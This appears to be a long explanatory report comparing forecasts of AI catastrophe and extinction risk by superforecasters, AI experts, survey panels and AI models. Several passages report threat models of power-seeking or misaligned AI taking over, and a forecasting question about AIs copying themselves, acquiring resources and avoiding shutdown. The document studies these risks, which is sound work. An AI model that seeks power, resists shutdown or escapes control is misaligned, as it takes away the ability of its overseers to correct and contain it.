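The tournament's AI forecasts were made before ChatGPT, and the forecasters might have learned from the surprise. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd checked newer forecasts against 18 months of progress. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though not by much. What they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

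| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
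| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 |

The researchers in the top row were more than 1,000 respondents to the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, whose results are now online. Their forecast was off by 28 years, on a subject much closer to their work than human extinction. Todd also did not expect the same kind of breakthrough, giving it a 7% chance by December 2027.

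Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to score, including some of his own, and most of them concern a single trend. A group that always predicts rapid progress will look skilled after 18 months of rapid progress. A single measure can also mislead. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, yet Todd estimates that events overall have moved at only 70–90% of the speed in its scenario. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Still, superforecasters made the same kind of mistake in 2022 and again more recently, so their record on geopolitics is a poor reason to prefer their dates for AI.

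### From benchmark scores to 2100

This record gives only limited reason to change one's view of the 0.38%. AI extinction requires that someone builds very powerful AI, that people lose control of it or misuse it, and that nearly everyone dies as a result. Forecasts of exam scores and revenue test judgement about how fast AI develops, but hardly test judgement about the other steps.

The follow-up questionnaire makes it possible to estimate how much a mistake about speed would matter. Suppose one person held both of the superforecasters' medians: a 0.225% chance of AI extinction by 2100, rising to 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Extinction after AGI is only one part of the total, so

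P(AGI by 2070) × 1% ≤ 0.225%,

and this person can't give AGI by 2070 more than a 22.5% chance. If they now raised that chance to 90% and kept the 1%, their estimate of extinction would rise to at least 0.9%. That is four times the old figure, but still less than half of the 2% that the AI experts gave with no assumption about AGI. The calculation is rough, because medians don't combine like one person's beliefs and the two questions defined extinction differently. It does suggest that superforecasters could correct their whole error about speed and remain much less worried than the experts.

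*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* calls the tournament's forecasts a "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes, because the forecasters had good records, access to experts and incentives to do well, but it cautions that the forecasts could still be wrong. The case is weaker for AI extinction, because the good records came from short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, and the prizes for accuracy covered only questions that end by 2030. The tournament shows what people believe after long thought better than a quick survey would, but it can't show that their estimates are correct.

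The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030, and the institute hopes to compare forecasters' accuracy over five to eight years with their views on extinction. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but both groups will still have to judge how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

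## Panels of fewer than a hundred people

Four months of debate in the tournament had not shown why AI experts and superforecasters disagreed. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again, with 22 people and AI as the only subject. Half of them were worried about AI and half were sceptical, and the institute paid them by the hour to work out together why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after eight weeks the median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

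### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute picked these people for their opinions. Every sceptic had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of the 11 were superforecasters. For the other group, the institute wanted people who would probably put it above 10%. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

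The two medians therefore mostly reflect how the institute chose each group, and neither is an estimate of what AI experts or forecasters in general believe. Combining the two groups' forecasts would give a worse estimate. The mean of all 22 final forecasts is 12.1%, but if the institute had recruited 15 sceptics and seven worried people with the same average views, the mean would have been 7.9%. The median of all 22 is 2.2%, which is the midpoint between the forecasts of the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the other group.

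| Group | Median at the start | Range at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned (11) | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical (11) | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The medians moved a little closer together, but little of this was due to the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

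The definition of the event was unusually strict. Humanity had to go extinct, or for at least a million years its population had to stay below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year. Permanent disempowerment on its own would not count. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project agreed with the concerned group on most points but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome from AI. On that view, the 20% excludes most of the risk of an extremely bad outcome.

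### Where the two groups disagreed

By the end of the smaller project, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and institute staff had moderated about 35 hour-long video calls between members of opposite groups. Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the two sides hadn't properly understood each other, but that explanation doesn't fit the smaller project.

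Events expected before 2030 didn't explain much either. The participants searched for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with someone who starts at 25% and thinks a certain event is 20% likely. If it happens, this person will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, rise to 29.7%. The two possibilities have to average out to the present forecast:

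0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The same rule means that a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever moving up to 1%, so no single question is likely to change that sceptic's mind. The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

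Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Sceptics put the chance at 90% and concerned participants at 88%. The two groups disagreed about how soon serious harm would follow.

| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
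| Serious harm from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Serious harm from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Serious harm from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Serious harm from AI at any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

"Serious harm" here means extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their 30% total because the medians of parts need not sum to the median of the whole. Forecasters who are 20 percentage points apart on 2100 come within 10 points of each other on the next thousand years, partly because the question groups low life satisfaction with extinction. No forecaster has a track record on predictions that far ahead.

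Rosenberg and colleagues found two ways of reasoning beneath the disagreement about dates. Sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, while concerned participants did the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are four independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 6% when extinction needs all four and 94% when survival does. Neither side could prove that its list was the natural one to use.

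Both groups also relied on people they already trusted. The most informative question for the median sceptic was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. The second most informative question for the other group was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, but the median sceptic would have learned nothing from finding out that they had.

Better conversation did not close the gap between the two views among the twenty-two participants. The group was large enough to test this, but too small and too carefully picked to show how common either view is. Some of their answers were also unstable. When asked to imagine that AIs had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the concerned participants gave much higher forecasts after ten minutes' thought. After an hour on the same question, their median fell to 17%, below where it had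 started.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's estimate is the best-known public attempt to calculate the risk of AI disaster by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) splits the danger into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote the report alone, though many others commented on it.

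Open Philanthropy then published outside reviews by 12 people, ten of them named. It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment, under a contract it put at $231,000, to have 21 superforecasters judge the same premises. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own forecasts. The group's medians date from May 2023.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
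|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power is for | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power after release and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
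| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The table shows much more clearly than the totals where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed. The probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so the superforecasters thought it twice as likely that people would face tempting and dangerous systems. The probabilities for the last three multiply to 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters, about a 50-fold difference. The superforecasters apparently expected people to prevent the worst damage or contain it.

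Part of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from the sixth premise, which is largely a moral question, since two people could foresee the same permanent loss of human power and disagree on whether it ruins humanity's prospects. If the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for that premise, the product of their estimates would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

Their overall estimate of 1% is also five times the product of their medians. Multiplying medians may explain some of the gap, but the gap also fits an old complaint about long chains of premises. People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, and may forget that a world in which the first four premises have come true is already in serious trouble. Carlsmith discusses both problems and adds that the result is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without one of the premises being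 true.

Multiplication also magnifies small doubts. If Carlsmith had been ten percentage points more pessimistic about each of the first five premises, the total would have been 12%, while ten points more optimism about each would have made it 1.8%. Few people can say whether their confidence in something like the third premise is 40% or 50%, and Carlsmith calls the numbers "highly-unstable". In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from 5%, which some people still quote, to more than 10%, without attaching new probabilities to the six premises in the report.

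The 12 earlier reviewers gave estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a difference of more than three million times. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, mainly because he put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. Another philosopher, Christian Tarsney, arrived at 3.5%, close to the original estimate. Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers for what they could say about the argument, so an average of their estimates would reflect only that choice. Their objections are more useful because each one addresses a specific premise.

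The 21 superforecasters are more plausible as an independent check, because Good Judgment selected them for past accuracy, though only on short-range questions, rather than for interest in AI. Carlsmith later wrote that their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, and that he didn't know how far to defer to their numbers on a question about 2070. He also acknowledged a bias on his own side, because the people he talked to most about AI risk, including friends and colleagues, were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it.

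### Asking people who study the risk

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks for the probabilities of various disasters. Hadshar and the institute list the result for extinction by AI as 5% by 2100. Thousands of AI authors gave the same median 15 years later, but that doesn't confirm the estimate, because the people in Oxford had come to a meeting about catastrophes and were thinking about machines that nobody knew how to build. The survey is useful as history because it shows that a figure of around 5% was in circulation before modern language models existed.

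In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, most of them at six organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and his own institute. Forty-four (38%) replied. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that too little technical safety research would leave the future's value "drastically less than it could have been", and a 30% chance that the same loss would occur because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean estimates were roughly 30% and 40%.

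Neither question mentioned extinction or set a deadline, though the answers are often called probabilities of doom. A future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible. One respondent pointed out this ambiguity and chose a number between their answers to the two readings. Another answered 50% to the second question but said the answer would be about 15% on a narrower reading.

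The 44 people who answered are more than a third of the 117 people in the group, so random sampling error hardly matters, but the missing answers from the other 73 could change the result. At least 22 of the 44 answered 20% or more to the first question. If none of the other 73 would have done so, the share among all 117 could be as low as 19%. Bensinger warned that people's views might have influenced whether they replied.

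In a forum discussion shortly before the survey, he had repeated his prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the first risk above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. Some of them may have read the discussion and known what he expected. Even so, the survey is good evidence that many people in the field in 2021 thought the danger was substantial. It can't show what AI researchers in general thought, given who goes into AI safety.

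Samotsvety is a team of forecasters chosen for their strong records in online competitions. In September 2022 it published a forecast of a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came first. For each question the team dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest, so that one extreme forecast could not dominate the result. Eli Lifland, who helped found the team and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had also reviewed Carlsmith's report.

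Skill at short-range forecasting doesn't lead people to the same probability of AI catastrophe, so it can't be relied on to settle the matter. Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, while the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises gave a 1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. Both groups had excellent records. Takeover is a broader event than existential catastrophe, and the later date allows 30 more years, but those differences probably don't account for a factor of 25.

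### Epidemics in 2028

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Specifying a year, a death toll and a cause makes the forecast easier to judge, although investigators might disagree about the cause.

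The participants also said how their forecasts would change if AI reached certain abilities, and how much safeguards would then help.

| Scenario | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

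In the influenza scenario, the experts estimate that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk. The safeguards include protection against attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty on the sellers to screen customers and orders. Unlike an overall p(doom), this kind of estimate shows what the experts think would work.

The generalists and experts gave similar answers about the effect of AI's abilities, whereas the two groups in the tournament differed eightfold on AI extinction. A concrete event three years away may leave less room for differences in outlook. But the institute did not recruit people for their disagreement here, and several of its recruiting sources, such as workshops on AI and biosecurity, would attract experts who already took the subject seriously. The panel's answers therefore can't be taken as representative of biologists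 as a whole.

OpenAI's o3 model met one of the conditions by April 2025, within months of the survey, when it matched the virologists on the test. Most participants had expected this to take until after 2030. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test can't have thought AI was more than 20% likely to pass in time, because 0.3 divided by 1.5 is 0.2. If the experts meant their conditional answers, their forecast for 2028 should now be about 1.5%, five times the published baseline.

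As with extinction, the absence of a catastrophe will do little to show which number was better, because it will favour 0.3% over 1.5% by only 1.01 to 1. People can check the forecasts of AI's abilities, though, and on the virology test most of the panel expected AI to reach the result at least five years later than it did.

People may also not know how they would react to news. In the 2023 project, concerned participants often said that particular new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but three of them then lowered their forecasts because of the policy response to GPT-4. The biosecurity experts might have similar trouble, so although their answers imply the fivefold increase, only asking them again would show whether they accept it.

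## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI roughly once a month. The institute plans to continue it for at least three years. In the summer of 2026, the panel's median expert put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Neither number is the panel's overall estimate.

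*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel after its first three surveys, which the institute calls waves. By then, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public had completed at least one wave.

### Recruitment and pay

The institute looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult. It compiled its lists from citation records, top-rated conference papers, the staff of AI companies and think tanks, and *Time* magazine's selections of influential people in AI.

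| Profession | People on the lists | Of these, took part | Share | All panel members, by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

Most of the other 59 experts presumably joined on a colleague's recommendation, since the institute sent 172 invitations based on such recommendations. The 7% rate is less than half the 15% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the institute asked for about nine hours a year rather than 16 minutes. Superforecasters joined at a much higher rate, with 60 of the 67 invited taking part.

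Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 a survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes, so experts earned about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

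People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do most good, made up 14% of the experts invited to join the panel but 28% of those who answered. The institute defined such ties broadly, to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered.

To correct for this, the institute weights the answers so that the panel resembles the people on its original lists. An expert with ties to effective altruism counts about a third as much as one without. Murphy and colleagues found that the weights made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three waves. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of age or region, because membership of a movement is related to a person's opinions. But those waves covered topics such as electricity use and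 drug discovery, on which people worried about extinction may have no distinctive view. The weights could matter more for questions about catastrophe.

### Participation by wave

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues give the percentage by which each group shrank in Wave 3, which works out to 263 experts and 56 superforecasters.

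They also write that the number of experts fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2. That can't be right, because a 23% fall to 277 would mean Wave 1 had 360 experts, more than had taken part in all three waves combined. The figure makes sense if it includes superforecasters and the public, because a 23% fall to 1,357 would mean Wave 1 had 1,762 participants, just under the 1,799 people who had ever taken part. The number of experts alone fell by at most 18%.

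By Wave 8, in the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters from Wave 1 were still answering, at least two-thirds of those who started. At least 204 of the 264 must be experts. The institute's summary of Wave 9, held a few weeks later, doesn't give the number of people who answered the catastrophe questions. If people kept answering at the same rate, the expert medians come from 200 people or more.

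### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, much as the 2022 tournament did. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

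| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, no condition | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The tournament's AI experts gave a higher unconditional probability for 2100 than LEAP's experts give assuming rapid progress. The difference may come from who answered, since LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers and did not volunteer for months of debate about existential risk.

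A newspaper that reported "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would be describing one imagined future as if it were certain. To get an overall figure, a forecaster has to weight each future by its probability. The institute has also used a "moderate" scenario, so the sum has three parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 10%,

where m is the chance of catastrophe after moderate progress. The institute's summary has no value for m. If it were 5%, the overall figure would still vary a good deal with the reader's view of the next few years.

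| Chance of slow / moderate / rapid progress | Overall chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 60% / 35% / 5% | 3.5% |
| 30% / 50% / 20% | 5.1% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 7.7% |

Even with reliable group averages for each part, the institute would have to calculate a total for each expert and then combine the totals. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and would put catastrophe at 30% if it happened, while another says 10% and 2%. Rapid progress contributes 24 percentage points to the first expert's total and 0.2 to the second's, an average of 12.1. Multiplying their average answers, 45% and 16%, gives only 7.2.

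The gap between 2% and 10% also doesn't measure how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Many forecasters did argue that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. But progress could be slow until 2030 and then rapid in the 2030s, so the 2% includes some futures with very powerful AI. And a world where AI has advanced quickly without anyone restraining it may differ from ours in other ways that affect the risk.

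The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute also divided each person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by their probability of one from any cause. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If one person held all these medians, they would put the risk from other causes at about 5% in both scenarios. The experts seem to think that rapid AI progress would add a new danger without much changing the risk from other causes.

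The summary includes neither the superforecasters' medians for AI catastrophe nor the spread of anyone's answers. It does give their forecast for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the probability at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Although superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts here, they could still be far less worried than experts about AI catastrophe, which has a threshold of some 800 million deaths.

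In their written explanations, forecasters disagreed about whether early disasters would prompt protective laws before the toll reached a tenth of humanity. LEAP's experts also differed widely on easier subjects. In Wave 2, they estimated the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 81%. Forecasts of catastrophe, with a median of 10%, could vary at least as much.

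### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first report, from November 2025, is the most obvious place to look for the missing chance of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one, but those numbers were not probabilities.

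Yarrow Bouchard (2025) reproduced the survey question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. The institute had asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so they were predicting how a vote would split. Their answers are not the probabilities of the scenarios, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

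Two people with very different expectations could both have answered 23%.

| | Chance that progress is rapid | Share of the panel choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 80% | 20% | 4% + 19% = 23% |
| Ben | 30% | 72% | 2% | 21.6% + 1.4% = 23% |

Anna gives rapid progress a 5% chance but expects many panel members to say it happened even if it didn't. Ben gives it a 30% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it. Nobody can recover either probability from the published 23%.

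titotal, who took up Bouchard's criticism, found that the institute had mixed up three questions. It had asked for the share of panel members who would choose "rapid". A footnote described this as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text treated the answer as the probability that progress would be rapid. titotal also pointed out that the best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalises the square of the error, so an expert should report the average of the possible shares. If it penalised the plain size of the error, Ben should answer 2%, because he thinks it more likely than not that few people will choose "rapid".

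Few respondents would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The description of the scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted answering as if the question were about probability. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the report and its announcement within weeks. The corrected text states that the average expert predicted 23% of panel members would choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the format by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions. Ezra Karger also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, which other evidence supported. That is probably true of the findings about work and electricity. But the 23% was the closest thing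 in the report to a probability of transformative AI by 2030, and uncorrected copies with "23% chance" are still online. titotal suggested asking for both the vote share, which the institute could score, and the probability, which readers wanted.

Bouchard also called the slow scenario "extremely aggressive", because it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. People who expected almost no progress had no slower scenario to choose. In Wave 9, "slow progress" also means that AI improves.

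### AGI by 2050, on one condition

The institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
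- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article describes a stricter standard, which requires AI to beat the top human performance at the vast majority of such tasks.

Panel members estimated the chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert forecast a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

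The Forecasting Research Institute summarised this as a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which again drops a condition. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If one person held the experts' medians, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, the unconditional median is around 2057.

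This is late compared with other groups' estimates, especially as LEAP's definition is fairly easy to meet. It leaves out physical work, which both the AI Impacts survey and the stronger Metaculus question include, and it allows AI to cost more than people do. Yet the AI Impacts survey's estimate in 2023 was 2047, and Metaculus users now expect their version in 2030. Some panel members may have added a few years to give the majority time to agree that the definition has been met. The question also relies on the panel still existing to vote in 2065, although the institute has promised only to run it for at least three years.

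### Superforecasters and the benchmark

Summaries can also mislead readers about what forecasters think, even when every number is correct. In Wave 5, panel members predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group".

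Good Judgment, which manages the pool from which the institute recruits its superforecasters, objected to the word "bullish" in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It cited passages in the full report where forecasters explained that an early win for AI might not mean much. The human standard dates from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, many of them about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one of them might pass by luck.

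The complaint is mostly fair. Someone can predict an early date because they think AI forecasts well or because they think the test is easy to pass, and "bullish" fits only the first reason. The blog post mentioned that people debate the milestone's significance but left out their reasons. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' predictions.

### Changes of mind

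When AI Impacts repeats its survey, mostly different people answer, so a change in the median may reflect a change of opinion or of respondents. LEAP can compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones. It first did this in Wave 8, with a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

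| People who answered in both waves | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, four months of argument had hardly moved either group, so events may change forecasts more than debate does. The averages also conceal movement in both directions, since 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Surveys of two separate samples would have detected the small net change but not the people who had become less impressed with AI.

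The question concerned importance, not danger or dates. The institute first asked its AGI question in Wave 8 and its catastrophe questions in Wave 9, so the panel can't yet show whether its members have become more worried. The people who dropped out may also differ from those who remain, and their views might have changed in another way, though that wouldn't invalidate the changes among the 264.

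### The first scores

A lasting panel also lets the institute check forecasts against what happens. Early results suggest that LEAP's experts, like the tournament's participants, underestimated AI. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.

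Other forecasts have been closer. In Wave 8, experts expected that the best AI at the end of 2026 would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The estimate was reasonable, but AI had nearly reached it more than seven months before the end of 2026.

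Wave 9's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the question covered only first public releases, and these models were already public.

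Scores will help least with the 2% and the 10%. Each estimate depends on a different scenario, and at most one of the two scenarios can come true, so at most one estimate can be scored. If progress until 2030 is moderate, neither can be. The institute can identify the experts who best predicted AI's abilities and publish their estimates of catastrophe separately, which would be useful. In the tournament, though, accuracy on short-range questions barely correlated with people's views on extinction.

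## Forecasts made by AI systems

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched a dashboard of weekly forecasts by AI models on questions like the panel's. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models' median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by the end of 2050.

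The project is named the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), though Harford called it the "Automatic AI Risks Outlook." He noted that Philip Tetlock is part of it.

### Four models and a median

For its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute picks the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model runs its own web searches and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published figure is the unweighted median, which for four answers is the average of the middle two. *AIRO* gives the weekly schedule, but not how many times each model answers a question in a week or how many wordings of the question are used.

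The institute compared the run of 10 September with its human panel's answers to similar questions in May and June.

| Median chance that at least 10% of people die | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because of AI, AIRO models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Because of AI, panel experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause, AIRO models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
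| From any cause, panel experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The second row gives the panel's overall estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, which its slow and rapid scenarios did not provide. The models' estimate for 2100 is more than twice as high.

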